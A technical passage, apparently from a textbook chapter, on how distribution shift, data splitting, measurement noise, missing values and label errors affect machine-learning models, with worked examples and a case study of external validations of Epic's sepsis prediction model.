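err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + ½d + λ.

The first term on the right is the model's error rate at the old site, which a standard test estimates. The second is half of a divergence d between the inputs at the two sites. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the inputs at each site, and ½d is the largest difference between the two sites' fractions over all pairs of models. Computing it requires the models' answers to inputs from both sites, but no diagnoses. The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of old-site and new-site error that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class works well at both sites.

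The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. If h errs on a case at the new site, then either h* errs on it too or the two models disagree. So err_new(h) is at most err_new(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree at the new site.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement at the old site.
3. At the old site, two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err_old(h) + err_old(h*).

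Adding these up gives the bound, because err_old(h*) + err_new(h*) = λ.

In the X-ray example, suppose the class contains only two models, one that follows the mark and one that follows the sign. They disagree in 18.5% of cases at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, so ½d = 0.315. The sign model has the smallest joint error, so λ = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. For the mark model, the bound is 0.05 + 0.315 + 0.30 = 0.665, and its true error is 0.50. For the sign model, the bound is 0.765, and its true error is 0.15. The bound holds for both models but ranks them in the wrong order. Since d and λ are the same for every model in the class, the model with the lowest bound is always the one with the best score on the old test. Removing the mark from the images helps because it leaves only the sign model, which reduces d to zero and the bound to 0.45.

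Unlabelled data from the new site cannot determine λ, however much there is, because λ includes an error rate at that site, and measuring errors requires the true outcomes. At a different new hospital, the mark might agree with the diagnosis in 85% of cases and the sign in 50%. The images would look the same as before, with each of the four combinations of mark and sign in a quarter of them, but the mark model would now be the better one, and λ would be 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. Only the diagnoses would distinguish the two hospitals. Methods that rely on unlabelled data therefore have to assume that λ is small.

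### Splitting the data

The standard test fails even at its own job when related cases end up on both sides of the split. Suppose a developer has m images of each patient and assigns each image at random, with an 80% chance of going into the training set and a 20% chance of going into the test set. The probability that a test image has at least one companion from the same patient in the training set is

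1 − 0.2^(m−1),

which is 80% for two images per patient and 99.8% for five. A model could then ignore the disease, match each test image to its companion and repeat the companion's label, as the brain-scan networks described earlier probably did. If half the patients are ill and the model guesses when there is no companion, it scores 90% with two images per patient and 99.9% with five.

Keeping each patient's images together solves this problem, but a model can still score well by recognising the hospital instead of the illness. Suppose half the data come from a hospital where 80% of patients are ill and half from one where 20% are. A model that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from the image's border, can reach 80% accuracy on patients it has never seen. That score predicts its accuracy on new patients at those two hospitals, but not at a third. The right way to split the data therefore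 depends on where the model will be used.

| Intended use | Keep together | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospital | All images and visits of a patient | Patients absent from training |
| A new hospital, farm or region | All cases from a site | Sites absent from training |
| The same site in future | All cases from a year | Years after the training years |

Developers should split the data before any step that learns from it or copies it, such as choosing features or adding rotated versions of images, because these steps can leak information about the test set into training. Repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its test score also leaks this information, so developers need a third group of patients, sites or years for tuning. Mapmakers follow the same principle when they hold out whole blocks of land.

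This kind of split reduces the number of independent test cases. The lymph-node data in WILDS contain 455,954 image patches but come from only five hospitals. A test on one held-out hospital can measure accuracy there very precisely but provide little evidence about accuracy at a sixth hospital. If developers hold out each hospital in turn, they can at least see how much accuracy varies between them.

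### The gaps that WILDS measured

When Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS, most benchmarks had either no distribution shift or an artificial one, such as recoloured digits. WILDS instead splits data by hospital, camera, country or year. Some of its ten datasets test models on new sites. Others test them on groups that also occur in training and report the result for the group on which the model does worst, and some do both. The training data come from several sites, so that a training method can learn what varies between them. Most of the datasets also have a separate set of sites or later years for tuning.

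A lower score at a new site does not prove that the shift caused it, since the task may be harder there. Wheat ears, for example, are harder to count where they grow densely. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model, where possible, on a mixture that included data from the new sites, and tested both models there. The table gives five of their results.

| Task | Change | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
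|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in lymph-node tissue | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animal species in photographs | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Wealth from satellite images | New countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |

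Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications and gives each species equal weight. For the last three tasks, the fourth column comes from models trained on a mixture, so the gap is due to the shift. For tumours and animals, the fourth column comes from testing models on new images from the training sites, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The tumour results also had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points across repeated training runs.

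Shifts can also compound each other. In the land-use data, the differences between world regions appeared only when the images came from later years.

These figures describe networks from around 2020. They do not show how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out several real shifts that had little effect, including some between categories of product reviews. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York. Models trained on it performed worse for some groups and places, but training specifically on those groups and places did not help, so the shift was not the cause.

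### Does better accuracy at the old site help at the new one?

In the X-ray example, the model with the better test score is worse at the new hospital. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that such reversals are unusual for many image datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. After they rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 98% of the variance for satellite images from later years. For animal photos from new cameras, it explained 88% among models that had first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the rest. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings only moved a model along the line.

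The new accuracy was usually lower than the old, but predictably so. Miller and colleagues point out that bounds based on a divergence cannot express this, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies may be. They offer a simple model in which the two classes are normally distributed clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. In high dimensions a linear classifier then satisfies

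Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, a model with an old accuracy of 95% drops to 87.5%, and one with 85% drops to 77%, so their ranking stays the same.

The result holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. A shift in a random direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions, hardly affects any particular model. The X-ray example violates this condition because the only thing that changes is the feature that one of the models depends on.

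Accuracy on a standard test can correlate strongly with accuracy on shifted data even when models with nearly equal test scores perform differently on the shifted data, a problem called underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Among these 50 networks, accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict accuracy on pixelated ones. A standard test can therefore distinguish weak models from strong ones but be useless for choosing between models with nearly equal scores.

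The tumour data do not follow a line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced but did not remove it. One possible cause is that patches from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set contains much less independent information than its size suggests. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 photographs, filling the test set with near-copies increased the variation substantially.

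Koh and colleagues found that results from repeated runs varied only a little more at new sites than at old ones. Across eight of their datasets, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points at new sites and 2.0 at old ones. They suggest that training on several sites and tuning on another may have kept the difference small. They compared repeated runs of the same training procedure, whereas Miller and colleagues also compared different kinds of model, which may explain part of the disagreement.

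Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which other researchers had linked the type of building or land use to the region. For some networks, they also added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy at the old sites went with lower accuracy at the new ones. The two accuracies rose together when there were no wrong labels and, less closely, when networks trained on noisy labels stopped short of a perfect fit. In an experiment with coloured digits, the relation was similarly positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

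A model can fail at a new site because it has memorised wrong labels in its training data. Relevant features can't account for a wrong label, so the model has to put weight on irrelevant ones to memorise it. These weights do little harm while the irrelevant features keep their usual values. If many of those features shift in an unfavourable direction at a new site, the small effects add up and can reverse the prediction. More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets with wrong labels improved accuracy on the old distribution and reduced it on the new one.

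Sanyal and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels to datasets with artificial shortcuts, and used extreme noise in the satellite experiment. They show that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common. Their result still gives developers with unreliable labels a reason to distrust a model that fits its training data perfectly, even if it has the best test score.

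## What does poor-quality input data do to a model?

Training fits a model to the data as recorded, including any errors. A defect that stays the same from training to use therefore limits accuracy but rarely makes the model perform unexpectedly. A defect does more damage when it changes after training, or when it affects the labels that developers use to judge the model.

### Measurement noise

Let x be a true value, such as the moisture of the soil, and let w = x + u be the sensor's reading. The error u averages zero and is unrelated to everything else. The outcome y is βx plus influences unrelated to x. The best-fitting line through the readings has a slope equal to the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error adds nothing to the covariance, but it adds its own variance σu² to that of the readings:

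slope = β · σx² / (σx² + σu²).

The fraction is below 1, so noise flattens the slope, an effect called regression dilution. Researchers who want to know β can correct for it by measuring some people twice. The two readings share x but not their errors, so the correlation between them equals the fraction, which *Reflection on modern methods* calls the intracluster correlation coefficient. Dividing the slope by the fraction recovers β. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, provides software for the correction and describes situations where it is inappropriate.

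For prediction, the flattened slope is the better one as long as the noise stays the same. Suppose the outcome equals x exactly, and x has mean 0 and variance 1. A model with slope b then has an average squared error of

(1 − b)² + b²σu².

If the noise variance in training is 0.25, the model learns a slope of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The table compares this model's error with the errors of a model with the true slope of 1 and a model retrained for each noise level.

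| Noise variance in use | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect sensor) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 (as in training) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a noisier sensor, the original model's error rises to 0.68. Retraining changes the slope to 0.5 but only reduces the error to 0.50, so some of the error is unavoidable. With a perfect sensor, the original model still has an error of 0.04 because its slope was fitted to the old sensor. Changing the sensor produces concept shift because it changes the relation between the reading and the outcome, even though the relation between x and the outcome is the same in every row. In clinical research, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* lists such differences in measurement among the reasons models perform worse in practice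 than in development.

Retraining needs new labelled data, but averaging repeated readings can sometimes fix the problem without it. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings that each have a noise variance of 1 reduces the noise variance to 0.25, the same as in training, and brings the error back to 0.20.

Noise can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. Suppose a second feature tracks x only at the training site, with a noise variance of 0.25. If the sensor's noise variance is also 0.25, the best model gives each feature a weight of 0.44. If the sensor's noise variance is 1, the sensor's weight falls to 0.17 and the shortcut's rises to 0.67.

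### Missing values

Whether a value is missing can reveal a lot about a patient. Doctors order a blood test when they are worried, so merely having a result is a sign of danger, whatever the result. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) calls this selective measurement, meaning that the decision to record a value depends on the patient's characteristics or disease.

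For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, and that doctors order a certain test for 80% of those who die and 20% of those who survive. Of the 260 patients with a result, 80 die, or 31%. Of the 740 without one, 20 die, or 2.7%. A model that uses only the presence of a result can therefore separate high from low risk quite well. If patients remain equally ill but the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, the model assigns all 1,000 a risk of 31%, three times the true average. If the laboratory instead runs out of reagent and tests nobody, the model assigns the same patients a risk of 2.7%.

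Most models need a number in every field, so developers fill in the missing values, which is called imputation. The simplest method inserts the average of the recorded values. In the example, this would make untested patients look sicker than they are, because the recorded values come mostly from patients who worried their doctors. A better method predicts each missing value from the patient's other data. It works if the values are missing at random, as defined earlier, so that the other data account for the doctor's decision to test. Developers can also add a missingness indicator, a feature that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise. The model can then learn from the doctor's decision, but it also comes to depend on local testing habits.

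*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) measured how well such information transfers between hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One version used the measured values and their trends, and another also used the timing and frequency of the measurements. The table shows how much the additional features changed the log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Negative numbers are improvements.

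| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | Same institution, later years | −0.0056 |
| One institution | 204 other hospitals | +0.0011 |
| Many hospitals | Other hospitals in the same database | −0.0040 |
| Many hospitals | The single institution, later years | −0.0038 |

The 95% confidence interval for the second row runs from −0.0009 to +0.0036, so the features may have been slightly harmful or slightly useful there. They were harmful (+0.0034) when every hospital had equal weight. Training on many hospitals made the features transferable, even when Pike reduced the larger training set to the size of the smaller one, possibly because a model trained on varied measurement habits cannot rely on those of a single hospital. Trends in the measured values improved prediction everywhere.

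Pike also deleted three quarters of the measurements at random from the multi-hospital test records. The timing features then increased log loss by 0.0050. After retraining on equally sparse records, they reduced it by 0.0041, but the retrained model's log loss on complete records was 0.0175 higher than before retraining. The study is a single-author preprint, and the differences are small compared with a total log loss of about 0.29. Also, doctors who order fewer tests do not omit them at random.

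### Wrong labels in the training data

Random labelling errors do less harm when they are equally common in both directions. If 20% of "yes" labels and 20% of "no" labels are flipped at random, a patient whose true probability of disease is p is recorded as having it with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. This exceeds one half exactly when p does, so a model that learned the recorded probabilities perfectly would give the same yes-or-no answers as if the labels were correct, although its confidence would be wrong. One-sided errors change the answers. If doctors overlook 40% of cases and never report a disease that is absent, the recorded probability is 0.6p, and the model answers "yes" only when p exceeds about 83%.

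Neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, as Sanyal and colleagues' networks did. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with ten methods designed to prevent this memorisation.

One group of methods changes the loss function. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. If a label is wrong and the model rightly gives it a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A few wrong labels can therefore have a strong pull. The loss 1 − p never exceeds 1. With K classes, it also adds up to K − 1 over all possible labels, whatever the model predicts. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the expected loss is therefore

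(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (1 − p_true) + η,

where p_true is the probability given to the correct class. With nine classes and half the labels wrong, this is 0.44 · (1 − p_true) + 0.5, which is lowest when p_true is 1, just as it would be with clean labels. Symmetric cross-entropy, one of the methods tested, adds a term proportional to 1 − p to the ordinary loss.

Other methods try to identify which labels are correct. Networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so images with a small loss early in training are more likely to have correct labels. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the images with the smallest losses for the other to learn from. Such methods typically need an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

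Ma and colleagues tested the methods on datasets including images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They corrupted half of the training labels, either at random or by substituting plausible classes from another network's predictions for each image. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Method | Random errors, best stopping point | Random errors, end of training | Plausible errors, best stopping point | Plausible errors, end of training |
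|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 52.3% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.3% | 58.8% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |

The "best stopping point" is where accuracy was highest on a validation set that also contained wrong labels, so developers could find it in practice. For random errors, stopping ordinary training at that point worked almost as well as the special loss and better than co-teaching. The special methods were worth using for plausible errors, which are closer to the errors doctors make. With 90% of the labels corrupted, no method reached 30% accuracy. Ma and colleagues also report that performance fell substantially on datasets with real labelling errors.

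### Wrong labels in the test data

Wrong test labels distort a model's measured performance without changing the model itself. Hospitals increasingly use large language models to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, then test other models against these labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated how errors in such labels affect measured performance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a diagnostic model is always right. If all 100 ill patients are labelled correctly but 10% of the 900 healthy ones are wrongly labelled ill, 190 patients are labelled ill in total. The model identifies only 100 of them as ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. The paper's abstract gives the same figure for an error rate of 5% among the healthy, but the same calculation with that rate gives 100/145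 = 69%.

The simulation assumes that the labels and the model err independently. If they make the same mistakes, the measured performance is too high. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this for large X-ray collections whose labels come from rule-based software that searches radiology reports. A model can learn to reproduce the software's errors and still score well, because the labels used to test it contain the same errors.

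*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. The researchers used confident learning, which compares each label with the probabilities from a model that did not train on that example, estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class, and flags the least plausible labels. For each flagged example they checked, they had five online workers look at it. On average 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, implying an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets and 6% for ImageNet. Experts who checked unflagged ImageNet images found problems in 16% of them, mostly because more than one label applied.

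Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first with the original labels ranked 29th with the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last moved to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are more likely than smaller ones to reproduce systematic labelling errors. Part of the reversal was unavoidable, because a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. The researchers also used a medium-sized network to help select the images, which may have favoured models similar to it.

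Label errors in a test set matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the models' apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark drawn partly from ImageNet, 42 to 48% of the apparent errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated that test sets derived from ImageNet have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's own.

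The usual remedy is to have people relabel the suspicious cases. In medicine, *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) proposes that senior physicians review only the images an algorithm has flagged. Expert review will not settle every case, though. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites disagreement between radiologists of nearly 25% in some tasks. It also reports that confident learning misses many wrong labels, particularly when those labels have already degraded the model that does the flagging. If people review only the cases where a model disagrees with the label, their corrections can only raise that model's measured accuracy, because nobody checks the cases where the model and the label agree but are both wrong.

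### Sensor faults and unit errors

*A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (Benedick, Robert and Le Traon, 2021) describes tests of models on sensor recordings with two injected faults. Both faults occur when a network carries readings without checking that they arrive complete and in order. The researchers either swapped up to 20% of the readings with others at most ten positions earlier, or deleted up to 20% and filled each gap with the average of its neighbours. They trained seven algorithms on 20 public datasets and tested the 53 models whose accuracy on undisturbed data was above 90%.

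Swapping 5% of the readings over short distances reduced the accuracy of two types of neural network by about 10% on average. In the worst setting, their accuracy fell by about 30%, while three other types lost only 3 to 5%. Deleting readings had little effect on most models because the filled-in values were close to the lost ones. In one exception, accuracy fell by 21 to 41%.

The researchers then recorded their own data with a light sensor in a model factory. On this data the order reversed, and the previously fragile networks were among the more robust. They also trained decision trees to predict from a dataset's properties whether swapping would harm a model. On the factory data, the trees were right in only 12 to 43% of cases for the neural networks. Developers therefore have to inject the expected faults into their own data and measure the effect.

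Unit errors are harder on a model than random noise because they push every value in the same direction. A blood glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre is 99 in milligrams per decilitre, so a model that expects the first unit and receives the second will treat a healthy person as an extreme case. A simple range check catches this error, because 99 is implausible in the first unit. It does not catch a temperature of 41 degrees Fahrenheit in a field that should be in Celsius, since 41 °C is possible on a very hot day. Such errors call for checks that compare several values:

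- a reading against the previous one, to find jumps and sensors stuck at one value
- a station against its neighbours
- one field against another that should determine it, such as a region against its postal code
- the time of a reading against the time of the prediction, to find stale data

A value that fails a check may still be correct, so the check should trigger a review or an alarm, and the record should keep the original value.

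### How cleaning can do harm

In the hospital example, deleting incomplete records would leave only the 260 tested patients and raise the death rate in the data from 10% to 31%. Deleting extreme values removes faulty readings, but it also removes real records of the hardest frosts and the sickest patients, which are often the cases that matter most.

Cleaning only the training data can also make predictions worse. In the noise example, a model trained on perfectly cleaned readings learns the true slope of 1. If the readings it receives in use still have a noise variance of 0.25, its error is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a model trained on the uncleaned readings. At a noise variance of 1, its error is 1.00, no better than always predicting the average. Developers should therefore process the data in the same way for training and for use.

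### Has the population changed, or the data pipeline?

If recorded soil moisture falls across a region, the cause may be a drought or a software update that replaced missing readings with zeros. The numbers can look the same in both cases, but only the drought affects the harvest. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method to distinguish real changes from data faults. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a failed link between two tables may have set their recorded listening to zero.

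Existing methods for estimating a model's current performance without new labels assume either that the population has changed or that the data were recorded wrongly. Importance weighting suits a changed population, because it gives more weight to old, labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. When customers really listened less, its estimate of the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was off by 0.01. When the link between tables had failed, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming no change at all (0.09). Optimal transport, which assumes a recording fault, was off by 0.05 for the failed link and 0.41 for the real change in behaviour.

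Leest and colleagues combine the two approaches in four steps.

1. They use the pipeline's own records to find out what has changed, such as how often a link failed, how old the data are or which software version processed them.
2. They reproduce each fault in old data with known outcomes. If age is missing for 60% of current customers, they delete it for 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
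3. They reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults have not touched.
4. They run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. Repeating this without one of the faults shows how much its repair would gain.

Tests of the method used real datasets in which the old and new data came from different populations, with faults added deliberately. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the added fault was missing data.

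| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Customer cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce the faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Combined method | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method was not always the best. For the F1 score on loan defaults, for example, assuming no change gave a smaller error (2.9 compared with 3.4). Taking the changed population into account improved estimates of the gain from a repair in every comparison.

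In a simulated twelve-week deployment with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the link to customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. An error in the coding of payment methods looked smaller but mattered most. In week 12, replacing stale listening data with current data was a correct repair, but it lowered the F1 score because the model missed more cancellations, even though it raised fewer false alarms.

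The method depends on knowing which faults have occurred, and its errors grew when the researchers left some of them unidentified. It also assumes that the variables used for reweighting capture the change in the population. In week 8 of the simulation, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply for reasons unrelated to the added faults. The method did not detect this drop.

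## What has happened in health care?

Machine learning models in hospitals mainly use patients' electronic records or medical images. Both kinds have performed worse when tested at new hospitals, with losses ranging from negligible to severe. For models that use records, part of an apparent loss can come from how researchers define the outcome and which predictions they count. Tests of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for patient records, show how hard it is to separate the effect of these choices from a real loss in performance.

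### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018 Epic released a model that repeatedly gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic fitted it to data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

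*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, the model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and detected 843 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the detected patients had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

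The trade publisher TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model identifies patients at risk 63% of the time. That figure is the model's AUROC, not its sensitivity, which was about half as high.

### How much was shift, and how much was the definition?

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described two ways in which Epic's definition of sepsis differed from his team's. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Singh did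 not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

The timing matters because the model's inputs include antibiotics. A score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, which makes the model look accurate without telling the doctor anything new. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan by taking the model's highest score for each hospitalisation and varying only the period from which that score could come.

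| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, so distribution shift cannot explain the differences. The drop of 0.25 between the first two rows is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan result, which is 0.13 to 0.20. A different evaluation rule could therefore have produced the gap without any shift. The table does not prove that it did, because Epic's rule differed from all three. Measuring exactly how much of the gap is due to shift would require applying Epic's definition to the Michigan records, or the Michigan definition to records from Epic's three development sites.

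The last row also needs care, because it covers only predictions made before doctors had ordered any antibiotics, fluids, blood culture or lactate test, when the model has less information. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median number of orders on record was 22 before the first of these orders, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To measure the effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the decline thus comes from having to predict earlier, which affects any model, and the additional decline in Epic's model is consistent with the suspicion that it depends on doctors' orders.

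The scoring rule may also explain how an AUROC can be below 0.5. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. If a patient without sepsis contributes scores from a stay of several days and a patient with sepsis contributes only those from the first few hours, even random scores will tend to rank the patient without sepsis higher.

### Nine hospitals and a meta-analysis

Comparing hospitals under a single definition gives cleaner evidence of shift. Lyons and colleagues did this in 2023 with more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

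A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, as explained earlier, so label shift alone does not explain the lower AUROCs. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to recognise among very sick patients, whose other illnesses produce similar signs. However, the evidence that the AUROC falls steadily as the sepsis rate rises is weak. The two hospitals with rates of about 12% had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and they account for most of the correlation of −0.8 across all nine hospitals. Among the other seven, with rates from 4.0% to 8.2%, the correlation is about −0.2.

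The hospital-by-hospital figures come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which searched for all external validations of Epic's predictive models published between January 2018 and August 2025. It found 22 studies, only three on sepsis. The table compares its pooled results with Epic's own figures for the five models that had more than one study.

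| What the model predicts | Studies | Pooled AUROC | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration model kept its performance on average, although results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The other four models fell short by 0.03 for readmission, 0.13 for end-of-life care, 0.15 for missed appointments and 0.11 to 0.18 for sepsis.

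The pooled sepsis figure of 0.65 rests on less independent evidence than one would expect from its 922,754 hospitalisations. Nine of the eleven pooled results come from Lyons and colleagues. The other two come from the Michigan studies of 2021 and 2024, which cover overlapping periods at the same hospital and therefore count many of the same patients twice. Almost all of the variation between the eleven results (99.7%) is beyond what chance would produce. With hospitals this different, the average is a poor guide to the result at another hospital.

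### Epic's replies and the second version

In 2021, Epic objected that the Michigan team had not fine-tuned the model before testing it and had chosen an alert threshold that produced many false alarms. It also argued that the 183 patients without timely antibiotics were the ones the model was meant to find. The threshold objection is weak because, as Kamran and colleagues note, Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The lack of local tuning is a more serious objection because it concerns distribution shift.

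An Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that the studies mostly tested first-generation models. The spokesperson also said that four health systems had independently validated the current sepsis model and that hospitals can adapt it to their own data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that validation. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had worked on the critical study of 2021, also worked on this one. The second version of the model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each one corrects errors of those before it. All four health systems fine-tuned it on their own historical records. The researchers then followed 227,091 encounters and identified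 sepsis using the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines signs of organ failure with orders for cultures and antibiotics. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
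| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site and threshold. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The dependence on doctors' orders that Kamran and colleagues had found in the first version is therefore much weaker in the new version.

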